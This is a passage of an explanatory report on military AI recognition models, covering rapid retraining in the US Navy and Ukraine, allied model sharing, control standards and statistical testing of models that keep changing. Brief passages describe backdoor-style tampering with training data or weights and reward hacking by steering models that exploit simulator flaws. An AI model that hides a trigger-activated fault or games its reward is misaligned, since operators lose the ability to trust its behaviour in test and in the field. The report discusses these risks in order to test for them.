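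| 6 months | 6 days | Deploying a model | Domino Data Lab, on its own site |
| 12 months | 6 days | Retraining a model | Domino Data Lab, on its own site |
| A year | A week | Getting ready for another country's mines | Robinson of Domino, as an example, to Stone |

A 97 percent cut from six months leaves five or six days, which is consistent with "a few days", "under a week" and Domino's six days. The 12-month figure for retraining appears only in Domino's material, and is hard to reconcile with the official six months for an update unless the officials were counting only the last part of the process. It is also unclear whether retraining and deployment take six days each or six days together, though Domino's August post refers to a "6 day cycle", which suggests together.

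Whether the Navy cut waiting or testing matters more than the exact number. Domino explained that recognition software used to wait for the vehicles' hardware maintenance, and that the team separated the two. If most of the six months was waiting, the Navy could remove it without testing the models any less. If the six months included long tests at sea, those tests now have to fit into less than a week. Nobody has published a breakdown, but waiting is the more likely explanation, since Domino gives it and six months is a long time to test one model. Even so, six days is a tight limit for everything from recording to installation.

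These figures all measure speed, not how many mines the models find. Commodore Shaun Lieb, whose task force used the system, said the Navy had updated its models while "remaining confident in their performance", but gave no detection rate. *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a U.S. Navy call for research, says that recognition gets worse in coastal waters, where marine life clutters the picture, because existing software was made for uniform seabeds with little life on them. Fast retraining may help if someone labels enough pictures from those waters, but a model retrained every week could still mistake fish for mines.

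### Ukraine's updates and battlefield data

Ukraine retrains models under more pressure than any AUKUS team. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews, gives an example of why. In 2022 a group of volunteers trained models on footage from fixed roadside cameras to track Russian columns on main roads. When the Russians withdrew from the north, the columns stopped coming and the models lost much of their use. The group, which became the defence ministry's Avengers team, had to start again with drone footage, which showed vehicles at different angles and sizes.

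The team's methods follow the cycle closely. It wrote common labelling rules, covering things such as resolution and season, because volunteers and private companies did much of the labelling. It built a validation set that shares no content with the training data. For a given Russian tank, this set includes images with other paint colours, camouflage, bushes and anti-drone nets, so it is a much harder test than more pictures of the same tank in a field. The team also found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were more accurate than one large model. Small models suit cheap onboard chips, and engineers can retrain one without changing the others. They retrain models often because both armies use decoys such as inflatable tanks.

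The clearest timetable CSIS gives is for Ukraine's Zvook system, a network of listening posts that uses microphones and a model to recognise drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type of drone or missile appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, then upgrades the software of all the stations remotely. CSIS does not say how long training or testing takes.

Officials have published no comparable timetable for attack drones. Many of these drones fly only once and carry their recognition model in a separate module about the size of a bar of soap. The simplest way to update them is to install the new model in the next batch, which leaves time to test it before launch. Drones with different versions of the model may then be in use on the same day.

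In March 2026 the Ukrainian government opened its labelled footage to Ukrainian companies and foreign partners, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) that Ukraine hopes to gain better models for its own use. The platform, Avengers Labs, is built around 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* from August. The ministry built a second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, with the American company Palantir. It started with pictures and thermal images of enemy drones, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. Ukrinform's *Over 100 Ukrainian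 companies training AI models using Brave1 Dataroom data* reports that more than 100 Ukrainian companies train models on the Dataroom's data.

Britain gained access to Avengers Labs through an agreement of 24 August 2026. Its first two projects concern fibre-optic cables used as sensors and low-power chips for uncrewed systems, according to Rozouvan (2026) in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*. A month later, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose further uses, according to Livingstone (2026) in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*.

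Companies can't take the data away. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, said in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that developers submit their training and validation code and the platform runs it. The ministry also removes identifying details and releases the data after a delay, Livingstone reported. These precautions protect soldiers, but a foreign model may be out of date by the length of the delay. Developers who can't browse the footage freely will also find it harder to spot wrong labels, so they have to trust the ministry's. A model also needs examples of what it should not attack, such as ambulances and tractors, but the ministry's published list covers only targets and doesn't show how much civilian traffic the frames contain.

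This matters because some of the models will steer weapons. Myronenko said that AI detects a target and recommends an attack, "but the decision ultimately lies with the operator". In August his ministry listed two common uses for models trained on the data. In one, an operator picks the target and the drone steers itself through the last part of the flight. In the other, an uncrewed system enters a set area, finds its own target and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". This second use is consistent with Myronenko's statement if the mission logic requires an operator to confirm the target. If it doesn't, the people who choose and label the frames help decide what the weapon attacks.

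## Can one country's model run on an ally's vehicle?

A model trained in one country can run on another country's vehicle, as the AUKUS partners announced after the Upavon trial. Loading it is mostly ordinary software work. Whether it will still recognise the right things is much less certain, because a model depends on the camera, labels and scenery it learned from. Since Upavon, Maritime Big Play, the partners' largest series of joint trials with uncrewed vessels, has focused mainly on sharing data and handing over control of vehicles. The governments' accounts of these trials don't describe a recognition model moving from one country's vessel to another's.

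### What has to match

Developers usually export a finished model to a common file format such as ONNX, which describes the layers and weights in a form many programs can read. The drone's computer then needs software that turns those layers into instructions for its chip. If the chip can't perform one of the model's operations, engineers have to replace that operation or run it more slowly on the main processor. A model that processes 20 images a second on a British drone might then process three on an Australian one.

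The images must also reach the model in the same format as its training images. Some software stores each pixel's colours in the order red, green, blue, and some in the order blue, green, red. If engineers mix up the two, the model runs without an error message, but it receives a rusty brown hull as blue.

Labels cause similar trouble. A model's output is a set of numbers, and a separate list gives each one a name. If number 7 is "armoured carrier" on the British list and "ambulance" on the Australian one, a drone with the wrong list shows the wrong name on the operator's screen. Even when each list is correct, the two countries' categories may not match. If a model labels all tracked vehicles simply as "tracked vehicle", an ally can't tell from its output whether it has found a tank. A vehicle's type also doesn't establish whose it is, since Russia and Ukraine, for example, both use T-72s.

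The detection then has to reach the ally's map, so both sides need the same message format, coordinate system and clock. If a report of a truck moving at 36 kilometres an hour arrives 20 seconds late and without a time stamp, the map will show the truck 200 metres from where it is.

Unlike a recognition model, a steering model needs access to the vehicle's controls, and what it learned about how one drone responds may be wrong for a heavier one.

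The last obstacle is security. The ally's technicians may not be cleared to handle the model file, and its drone may not be approved to store it. If the drone crashes in enemy territory, the enemy may recover the model's weights.

### The same tank through a different camera

Suppose Britain trains a model on images from a drone that flies at 120 metres. Its camera has a 12-millimetre lens and pixels 3 micrometres wide. The width of ground that one pixel covers is

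height × pixel width ÷ focal length,

which here is 3 centimetres. A tank 7 metres long is therefore about 233 pixels long in the image.

Australia loads the model onto a drone with the same image sensor but a 4-millimetre wide-angle lens. At the same height, each pixel covers 9 centimetres, so the tank is 78 pixels long and takes up a ninth as much of the image as before. The file loads, the signature is valid and detections appear on the screen. But the model's training images included few tanks that small, so it misses more of them.

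The Australian crew could fly the drone at 40 metres, which would restore the tank's size in the image but narrow the view and make the drone easier to shoot down. Software could enlarge the images but not restore the missing detail. The better remedy is to retrain the model on images from the Australian camera, then test it on other images from that camera. Until someone does that, the Australian operator can infer little from the British accuracy figure. Switching from a daylight camera to a thermal one is a bigger change and would normally require a different model.

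### Data, models, detections and control

Allies can share four quite different things, and official announcements often put them all under "interoperability".

| What allies share | What it requires | What the receiving operator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Data, such as images or sonar recordings | Agreed formats, enough bandwidth, and permission to release the recordings | Where, when and with which sensor the ally recorded them, and who labelled them |
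| A model | Suitable hardware, sensors and labels, and the right to run it | Its version, what it can recognise, which camera the testers used, and its known weaknesses |
| A model's detections | A common message format and clock | Which model and threshold produced them, how old they are, and whether a person confirmed them |
| Control of the vehicle | A secure two-way link, a single controller at a time, an agreed response to a lost link, and the owner's permission | The vehicle's position, fuel, task, weapons, limits and current models, the delay on the link, and who can take control back |

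Sharing data gives the receiving country the most independence, because it can use the data to train and test its own models. The Royal Navy took part in trials of data sharing at CWIX, an exercise in Poland in June 2025 (Royal Navy, 2025). The partners moved data from several uncrewed systems into one program, which let other nations use the data.

Sending detections takes far less bandwidth than sending images, but the receiver has to trust a model that it may never have tested. Confidence scores can be especially misleading, because detections scored 0.8 may be right 80 percent of the time with one country's model and only 60 percent of the time with another's. At the Army Warfighting Experiment in March 2026, a shared command hub let the partners exchange "mission data and sensor information" almost in real time, according to the Australian Department of Defence. The phrase could mean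 images or detections, and an operator needs the image to check whether a label is correct.

The closest thing to a documented model exchange at sea took place at Talisman Sabre 2025, where an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft used jointly developed algorithms to analyse signals from the AUKUS nations' sonobuoys. The algorithms therefore had to handle equipment from more than one country. Joint development is probably the easiest way to build a shared model, since the partners can train it on everyone's sensors from the start instead of fixing it later.

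### Maritime Big Play

The clearest demonstration of shared control came in October 2024, during a three-week trial in Australia called Autonomous Warrior. Operators in the United States controlled uncrewed systems near Jervis Bay in New South Wales, and operators there controlled systems off the American coast. gCaptain reported a similar demonstration at Repmus, a NATO technology exercise, where the three navies controlled vessels in Australia from a command centre in Portugal, more than 10,000 miles away.

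The AUKUS partners tested two pieces of shared infrastructure in 2024, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Partners Complete Successful Tests of Autonomous and Networked Systems* (2024). One was a network for linking different kinds of uncrewed vehicle. The other was the Common Control System, hardware and software meant to work across several types of vehicle. An AUKUS-wide version, combining the best parts of the three countries' systems, was still future work.

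At Talisman Sabre in July 2025, the partners tested handing over control of a very large British underwater vehicle that was in the UK. The official accounts differ slightly. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) wrote that Australia transferred "mission control" of the vehicle back to the UK from Jervis Bay. The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes* (2026) reports that people in Australia operated it remotely. Both can be true if the Australians operated the vehicle and then returned control. Neither account gives the commands they sent, the delay on the link or what the vehicle would have done if the link had failed.

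Those details matter more for human control than the distance does. An operator can direct a foreign vessel without knowing which recognition model it carries, so a successful handover does not show that the new operator understood the vessel's detections.

The exercise that began in late 2025 on Australia's east coast was larger, with more than 200 people and about 30 new systems. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) reported that an Australian one-way attack drone, the OWL-B, struck a target at range. It didn't say who controlled the drone or whether a learned model guided it. Companies adapted their equipment during the exercise, but the department didn't say whether they changed any models.

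The Royal Navy set out three aims for 2026: shared command software, a common baseline for autonomous equipment, and an AUKUS "test and reference environment" that simulates real operations. The test environment could help most with exchanging models. Australia could test a British model with a simulated Australian sensor before loading it onto a real vessel, and both countries could run the same tests and compare results. This would work only if the simulation reproduced the differences between their sensors, and the navy has not said whether it will.

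Much of the work reported since then has been on communications. Australian and American underwater acoustic systems worked together at the RIMPAC exercise off Hawaii in July 2026, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026). Australian Defence Magazine's *Trilateral experiment tests autonomous maritime systems* (2026) described a separate experiment with Japan at the exercise Keen Sword 27. A Japanese underwater vehicle sent its position to an Australian node, which passed it through an American gateway to an American ground station. A command then travelled back to the vehicle.

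That chain runs through equipment from three countries, and an order to abort could fail at any link. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, so the order takes about four seconds to cover 6 kilometres even if every device relays it immediately.

Engineers are responding to weak communication links by giving vehicles more autonomy. The latest Maritime Big Play, held off Southern California in October 2026, involved both crewed and autonomous systems (Singsit, *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*, 2026). The British company DAS showed software there that lets underwater vehicles cooperate "with less reliance on C2 orchestration", meaning less direction from a command centre (Newsroom America, *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play*, 2026). This makes sense where the enemy is jamming, but it complicates a handover,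 because an ally who takes over one vehicle may disrupt tasks that the fleet has divided among its members.

### Standards for messages and controls

NATO has long had a standard for sharing control of uncrewed aircraft, STANAG 4586, with five levels of access. At level 1, an ally receives the drone's data through another party's system, and at level 2, directly from the drone. Level 3 adds control of the camera or other payload. Level 4 adds control of the flight except for take-off and landing, and level 5 adds those. The levels are useful because "interoperable" can mean any of them. None of them covers whether the ally may change or even identify the model on board.

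Britain's SAPIENT standard deals with detections. Dstl wrote it, and the British standards body publishes it as BSI Flex 335 (BSI, 2024). It specifies the interfaces between sensors, "effectors" (devices that act on a target, such as jammers) and the fusion software that combines the sensors' reports. A company can connect its sensor to the network without handing over the model inside.

SAPIENT has a good record in defence against drones. The UK government reported that SAPIENT carried more than 70 connections between counter-drone and command systems in one NATO trial. The trial linked 17 sensor modules from different suppliers to 7 decision-making modules, and some worked as soon as they were plugged in. Dutch forces used SAPIENT-compliant equipment to intercept drones at the 2025 NATO summit in The Hague, according to the UK government's *Security breach averted*. The UK government has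 also announced that NATO plans to base a counter-drone recommendation on SAPIENT. But a quick connection shows only that one machine can read another's messages, and those messages can be wrong. For example, a sensor that mistakes birds for drones can report them as drones in the correct SAPIENT format.

The US Air Force's Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) covers the connection between software and aircraft. It separates flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft flying safely, from mission autonomy, which carries out tactical tasks. Briefing slides from the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center show that the aircraft's maker builds the flight part and another company can supply the mission part. According to the Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, engineers can move autonomy software between aircraft "in hours rather than months".

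The Air Force has now published the standard. Its Life Cycle Management Center argues in *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* that the separation allows rapid updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness". That is a sound reason for the design, but airworthiness means only that the aircraft is safe to fly, and a safe aircraft can still fly to the wrong target.

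### Have US combat drones swapped their software?

This has happened at least once, within a single flight, on aircraft from the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing drones to accompany crewed fighters. No comparable example from 2025 appears to be public. General Atomics first flew its YFQ-42A that August, whose push-button take-offs and landings used flight software, not the mission software that A-GRA is meant to make replaceable.

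In February 2026 the YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours under Sidekick, mission software from Collins Aerospace, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026). A person on the ground gave commands, which General Atomics said Sidekick carried out "with high accuracy", though the company published no measure of that accuracy.

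The swap took place on 24 February on Anduril's YFQ-44A. The aircraft took off and flew to a set point, where it activated Shield AI's Hivemind software. After a series of tests, it switched to Anduril's own software, Lattice, repeated the test points and landed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reported the flight and noted that the Air Force was not considering Lattice for the first batch of aircraft.

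This is good evidence that two companies' programs can work with one aircraft's flight controls. The description suggests that both programs were on board at take-off, so it isn't evidence that anyone can send new software to a drone during flight. Anduril didn't report whether one program performed better, or how much of either consisted of learned models.

The evidence that one program can move between aircraft is weaker. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* cites the two aircraft and two software suppliers as proof that mission software no longer depends on particular hardware. But Collins's Sidekick was paired with General Atomics's YFQ-42A, and Shield AI's Hivemind with Anduril's YFQ-44A. Running either program on the other aircraft would be a more direct test. Shield AI says Hivemind has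 run on several other aircraft, including a General Atomics drone and an Airbus helicopter, but this doesn't show how long each conversion took.

### Who may command an ally's drone?

Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an Australian combat drone, may become the first real test of allied control in this class. Defense One's *An Australian CCA flew in a Pacific exercise* (2026) reported that the drone flew beside American and allied aircraft in the exercise Valiant Shield in June 2026. According to Aviation Week's *Common Standard Opens Up CCA Sharing Between Australia, U.S*, a Boeing official said that American and Australian pilots would be technically able to take turns flying the same drone.

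Whether an ally has permission to command the vehicle is a separate question. Trevithick (2026), in *Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fighter Drones Could Be Commanded By U.S. Pilots*, found it unclear whether any other aircraft had commanded the Ghost Bat during the Valiant Shield exercise. General Kevin Schneider, who heads the US Air Force in the Pacific, said that most of the contact there was within the test community, and that operators from the two air forces could look at command arrangements and authorities later, as the work develops. The question is pressing because the Ghost Bat can be armed. Army Recognition reported that one launched an air-to-air missile at the end of 2025.

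Australia already lets ordinary American squadron pilots fly its F-35s under a formal agreement. A drone's software might make the decisions that a pilot makes in an F-35, so a similar agreement for drones would also have to settle who may authorise an attack, who can take back control, who approves a change of model and whose legal review of the weapon counts.

### Export rules, ownership and secret data

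American arms export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, cover military software as well as hardware. Giving a foreign engineer the weights of a targeting model can therefore count as an export, even if nothing crosses a border. The recipient generally needs American permission to pass the software on. Since September 2024, an exemption has allowed approved users in the three AUKUS countries to trade many controlled items without a separate licence for each, but it excludes a list of sensitive technologies. The exemption doesn't extend to Japan, so the three partners can't assume a model they share may also go to a Japanese vessel in the same exercise.

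Ownership can be just as difficult, because one government may own the images, a company the weights, and an ally the new examples used in retraining. If the contract only lets the ally run the model, the ally can't fix the camera problem described above. The ally needs the right to test and retrain the model, and both sides need to agree on who may use the improved version. A-GRA doesn't settle this, because a government can own the interface while a company owns the software that plugs into it.

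Countries also have good reasons to withhold training data. The images may reveal where a spy plane flew or how sharp its camera is. Sharing only the weights protects most of this information, but researchers have shown that someone with access to a model can sometimes work out whether a particular image was in its training data. The list of labels also shows which vehicles a country has photographed.

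### Accepting a model without seeing its training

The most likely danger in an ally's model is an honest mistake. For example, every training image of a certain launcher might come from one desert, or someone might have labelled a hundred fuel trucks as missile carriers. The receiving country can't find such errors by inspecting the model's weights, and it can't check the training data without the images.

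Deliberate tampering is less likely but harder to detect. Someone who corrupts the training data or the weights can make a model behave normally in ordinary tests but fail when a particular pattern appears. The ally offering the model may not know about the tampering. A signature doesn't protect against changes made before the ally signed the file.

The receiving country can best protect itself by testing the model on images it has taken with its own sensors and kept secret from the developers. This test is likely to reveal a poor match between the model and the camera, as well as many unintentional errors, though it can't rule out a rare hidden fault. The sender can help without releasing its images by describing where and when it took them, how many show each vehicle and who checked the labels. If the sender won't share those details, the receiving country could limit the model to suggesting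 places for a person to look, and search the same ground with a second model of its own.

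## How can a model be tested if it keeps changing?

If a country tests an ally's model on its own images and the ally retrains the model a week later, the results describe a version that is no longer in use. Computers can repeat many tests on each new version within hours, but live trials are slow and expensive. A force that updates its models every week will therefore depend partly on live trials of older versions, and must decide how far to rely on those results.

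### Why comprehensive testing no longer works

The US Department of Defense concluded in its February 2025 guidebook for government test teams that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

Engineers test an ordinary aircraft by flying it at a range of speeds and heights, then use the results to predict how it will behave in between. This works because the physics of flight makes most changes smooth, and because engineers know the main exceptions, such as the sudden changes near the speed of sound. Testers have no comparable theory for predicting where a learned model's performance will drop. A drone's model might detect a tank from 100 and 120 metres but miss it from 110 because of a shadow across the turret.

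Testers may struggle to reproduce that miss, since a slightly different haze or sun angle can change the model's answer again. The errors also don't follow a bell curve, so a model with small errors on average can still occasionally be very wrong. For this reason, the guidebook calls for measuring the worst case separately from the average. Standard statistical test plans tend to make learned models look more predictable than they are.

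Testers used to test one fixed configuration, which the force then fielded. With continuous retraining, the department wrote, "fixed test configurations are a thing of the past". Each retraining changes a model's performance, and nobody can generally predict how or by how much. Evaluators therefore have to draw conclusions about versions they haven't tested, and these conclusions are much weaker than those they could draw about a fixed design.

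### Testing before and after fielding

The guidebook recommends starting tests earlier and never stopping them entirely. Testers join while developers are still gathering data, and check whether the labels are right, whether the images cover the mission and whether anyone has tampered with them. They also check which score the developers are trying to raise, because a model will do poorly at anything that score doesn't measure.

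Next, testers try the model on its own. They then run it inside a simulation of the whole vehicle, on real hardware connected to a simulation, in a prototype, and finally in hardware close to the production version. If a problem at any stage comes from the model, developers may have to go back to the data, retrain, and repeat the earlier stages. The department acknowledges that this rework conflicts with the wish to keep building the vehicle.

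After fielding, a force can limit the risk by giving the system to a few users first. It should decide in advance how far performance may fall before somebody has to act. When engineers change the model, testers may need to update the test images and recheck both the model and the vehicle, and the system may need new certification. A programme would normally wind down its test team and simulators by this stage, but the department wants it to keep them.

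This process makes sense for a fighter aircraft, but it suits a team in the field much less well. A cycle of under ten hours, like the one Kimberly Sablon described for the AUKUS team, is too short for a new series of prototype flights. When the guidebook came out, the Pentagon also had not yet published procedures for formally accepting learned models or their training data. In practice, the safety of a fast update depends heavily on tests that a computer can repeat with little human labour.

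### Tests on stored images

The most direct test measures the model's error rate on held-out images. The result applies only to conditions like those in the images, and it becomes less reliable as developers reuse the images. Each time developers see a score and adjust the model, they fit it a little more closely to that test, and if they retrain weekly, they use the same images 52 times a year. The guidebook therefore suggests setting aside separate images for outside testers. It would be safer still to tell developers only whether the model passed, and to replace some of the images regularly.

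Testers also need to know how much the test images resemble the training images. If the two sets are too similar, as when both come from a single summer exercise, a high score is weak evidence. If they have almost nothing in common, the model will probably fail, and the testers will learn little from the failure. One measure, surprise adequacy, compares the activity inside the network on a new image with its activity on the training images. Like the drift monitoring in Project AMMO, it can help people choose which new images to label first, but it can't measure accuracy. Measures of how well a data set matches the mission were generally lacking in 2025, so the department expected experts to judge the match.

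Combinatorial coverage measures which combinations of conditions a data set contains. Suppose testers care about four things, each with three possible values:

- the vehicle (tank, lorry or ambulance)
- the ground (grass, snow or sand)
- the light (noon, dusk or overcast)
- the height of the drone (50, 100 or 150 metres)

There are 81 full combinations, but only 54 pairs, such as "ambulance on snow" or "dusk at 150 metres". Nine well-chosen images can contain all 54. If the training images contain 45 of the pairs, their coverage is 83 percent, and the team can photograph the nine missing pairs next. A related measure, set difference combinatorial coverage, is the share of combinations in one data set that are missing from another. Testers can use it to find conditions that appear in footage from the front but not in the training data.

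As an example of such a gap, the guidebook cites a self-driving car that hit an articulated bus in San Francisco, where such buses are common. It attributes the crash partly to tests that did not cover all the safety-critical features of the streets. The Pentagon's operational test office has sponsored research on the problem, and the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) includes a project on data coverage. But full coverage doesn't mean that the model gives the right answers. A single picture of an ambulance on snow may count as covering that condition, but it is barely a test. The measure also counts only the conditions that people list, so a data set with no anti-drone nets can still reach 100 percent if nobody listed them.

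### Tests without an answer key

After a model is retrained near the front, the newest footage is the most relevant for testing it but the least likely to have labels. Metamorphic tests don't need labels because they check how the model's answer changes when testers change the image. If testers flip a picture of a tank horizontally, the label should stay the same. If they shift the tank 100 pixels to the right, the box around it should move by the same distance. A computer can run thousands of these checks as soon as training ends. They reveal inconsistent answers but can miss consistent errors, so a model that calls an ambulance a tank in both the original and the flipped picture would pass.

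Differential tests compare the outputs of two models on the same image. If the old and new versions give different results for a vehicle, at least one is wrong, so a person should check the image. This saves a great deal of labour, but it can't find mistakes that both versions make.

In an adversarial test, testers deliberately search for failures. A program might vary the camouflage, viewing angle and shadows on a simulated tank, keep the changes that lower the model's score, and then vary those further. This can find weak points that fall between the conditions covered by an ordinary test plan. For steering models, testers also look for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. A model flying a simulated fighter might learn to win by exploiting a flaw in the simulator's aerodynamics.

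Any failure the search finds is a real weakness, at least in the simulator, but a search that finds none may have tested the wrong cases. Retraining can also fix an old weakness and create a new one, so the team needs to repeat the search afterward, not just replay the attacks that worked last time.

### From simulation to live trials

Simulation lets testers try thousands of cases, including ones too dangerous to fly, and repeat them exactly for each new version. For the most realistic results, the guidebook recommends running the vehicle's actual software on its intended processor, since testers may otherwise miss important failures. The main weakness of simulation is that a learned model may rely on details that people don't notice. If simulated snow lacks the glare of real snow, a model may do well in the simulator and badly in the field, or the reverse. Testers have to check the simulator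 against live trials, which usually cover only a small part of the conditions it can simulate.

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the real flight computer to simulated sensors and surroundings. It can reveal a chip that overheats, a compressed model whose outputs differ from the original's, or a steering command that arrives a tenth of a second late. Engineers can repeat it on the ground after each update. But the camera's view is simulated, so the test adds little evidence about whether the model can recognise a real tank.

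Live trials involve the real camera, dust, vibration and people. The department recommends assessing training with representative soldiers instead of engineers or specially chosen crews, because an expert may quietly correct mistakes that would confuse an ordinary operator. Live trials provide the most realistic evidence short of combat, but few are held, and organisers who value safety will avoid many of the conditions of war.

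### What can mathematics prove?

Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a program has some property for every input within set limits, which no finite number of trials can do. For a steering model, the property might be that it never commands a dive when the aircraft is below 100 metres. For a recognition model, it might be that changing the pixels of a given picture by less than 1 percent each never changes the label.

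A proof is possible only if somebody can write the property down exactly. Nobody has a formula for every picture of an ambulance, so a rule such as "never label an ambulance as a tank" can't be written that way. Size is another limit. The guidebook cites a tool, Neurify, that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, the small units that do a network's calculations, but many image models are far larger. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but a drone's computer rounds its numbers. Most importantly, a proof applies to only one set of weights. After retraining, the property may no longer hold, so the computer has to repeat the proof.

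### How many trials are enough?

If a model gives the right answer with probability *R* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is *R*ⁿ. A model that is right 95 percent of the time has about a 4.8 percent chance (0.95⁵⁹) of passing 59 in a row, and a worse model has an even smaller chance. So if a model passes all 59 trials, testers can claim at least 95 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence.

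The number of trials needed rises quickly with the level of reliability claimed. For 95 percent confidence, testers need 59 trials without a failure to support 95 percent reliability, 299 to support 99 percent, and 2,995 to support 99.9 percent. If they allow one failure, they need 93 trials for 95 percent reliability and 473 for 99 percent. Good models can also fail a small test. A model that is right 98 percent of the time has only a 30 percent chance of completing 59 trials without a failure.

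These figures depend on what counts as a trial. Fifty-nine frames of the same parked tank from one flight are closer to one trial than to 59, because whatever helps the model in the first frame helps it in the rest. Suppose a team makes 10 flights and takes 30 pictures on each. If the results within a flight have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction is

300 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 19,

so the 300 pictures carry about as much weight as 19 independent ones. A report of "300 successful detections" can therefore be much weaker evidence than it looks.

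### How much of this evidence survives a retraining?

The 59 trials were run with the old weights, so they are evidence of the model's reliability with the new weights only if there is some reason to think the results also apply to them. The tests of the airframe, the camera and the radio link still count, and so does most of what the operators learned.

The team can connect the old test results to the new model by comparing the two models' answers. If the new model is wrong about a picture, either the old model was wrong too or the two models disagree. The new error rate therefore can't be higher than the old error rate plus the rate of disagreement. Suppose the 59 trials showed that the old model is wrong at most 5 percent of the time. The team then runs both models on 299 fresh, independent pictures from the same conditions, and they agree on every one. This limits disagreement to 1 percent,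 so the new model is wrong at most 6 percent of the time. Confidence falls from 95 to 90 percent because either limit could be wrong. The comparison takes little work because nobody has to label the 299 pictures.

The team retrained the model to change some of its answers, so the method works best for vehicles that the model already recognised, because its answers for those should not have changed. The new vehicle needs its own trials. If the team cannot get fifty-nine independent sightings, perhaps because the vehicle appeared at the front only last week, the operator should treat the new label as a suggestion to check.

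Old trials can also lose their value when the enemy changes. If the other side starts covering its tanks with nets, results from trials on uncovered tanks are out of date for both the old and the updated model.

A team that keeps retraining a model and releases the first version to pass a test can easily release one that isn't good enough. Suppose it produces 14 versions, each slightly less than 95 percent reliable, and gives each one a fresh 59-trial test. Each version has nearly a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 50 percent. Testers should count the failed versions as well as the one that passed.

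The guidebook recommends keeping test data from a system's entire history, partly because it indicates how much future upgrades are likely to change the system's behaviour. If 20 retrainings each moved the error rate by less than 1 percentage point, the next one probably will too. But past results are weaker evidence when the next retraining adds a new sensor or a new kind of target.

### A better score and a more dangerous model

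A regression test runs the old and new models on the same images to find errors that retraining introduced. Suppose the old model labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly. The new model corrects 40 of the 100 errors but mislabels 15 images that the old model got right. Accuracy rises from 90 to 92.5 percent.

The improvement is unlikely to be luck. The two models differ on 55 images, and if neither were better, a split as uneven as 40 to 15 would occur about once in a thousand tests. The new model would pass a release rule that required a statistically significant gain in accuracy.

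But all 15 new errors may be on ambulances. If the test set has 20 ambulances and the old model labelled 18 correctly, the new model labels only 3 correctly, a drop in accuracy from 90 to 15 percent. This could happen through forgetting, or because the new enemy vehicle has a similar boxy shape. If the new model mislabels the ambulances as "armoured carrier", the retraining has made it much more dangerous to the wounded, even though it is better on average.

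The team should therefore report results for each type of vehicle and refuse any update that does worse on ambulances, whatever the overall score. Testing each type separately requires many images. If the model labels all 20 ambulances in a test correctly, the team can be 95 percent confident only that it labels at least about 86 percent of ambulances correctly. To raise that figure to 95 percent, the team needs 59 independent pictures of ambulances, all labeled correctly. Meeting the same standard for 30 vehicle types takes 1,770 pictures, and testing in snow or darkness takes more.

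If the new model fails, the engineers will probably add ambulance pictures and retrain it, but they must not use the pictures from the test.

### The X-62A's changing software

The best public example of testing a learned system that changes between flights is an AI that steers an aircraft, not one that recognises targets. The X-62A is a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and hand its controls to an AI program. In early December 2022, developers in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme loaded their AI software into the X-62A and flew it several times over a few days (DARPA, 2023). The programme made 21 test flights up to September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024) and ended with dogfights against a human-piloted F-16.

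The team worked up to this gradually. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a progression from software simulation to hardware-in-the-loop simulation and then to live flight. The team practised defensive manoeuvres first in the air, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Two human pilots stayed in the cockpit for safety. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reported that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour during the dogfights.

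FLYING wrote that the team retrained the AI daily, and that engineers updated the flight control laws overnight and flew the result the next morning. Over the 21 flights, they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of almost 4,800 lines per flight. This figure counts program code, not learned weights, so it doesn't measure how many versions of the AI flew. In related tests, engineers switched between autonomy programs on the aircraft within minutes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory.

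Breaking Defense (2024) reported that, according to a DARPA video, the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. This is good evidence that a careful team with simulators and safety pilots can change learned flight software overnight without an accident, but weak evidence that any one version is reliable. Even if the software had stayed the same and every flight had counted as a success, 21 flights would support only about 87 percent reliability. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reported several engagements against F-16s, but no win rate appears to be public.

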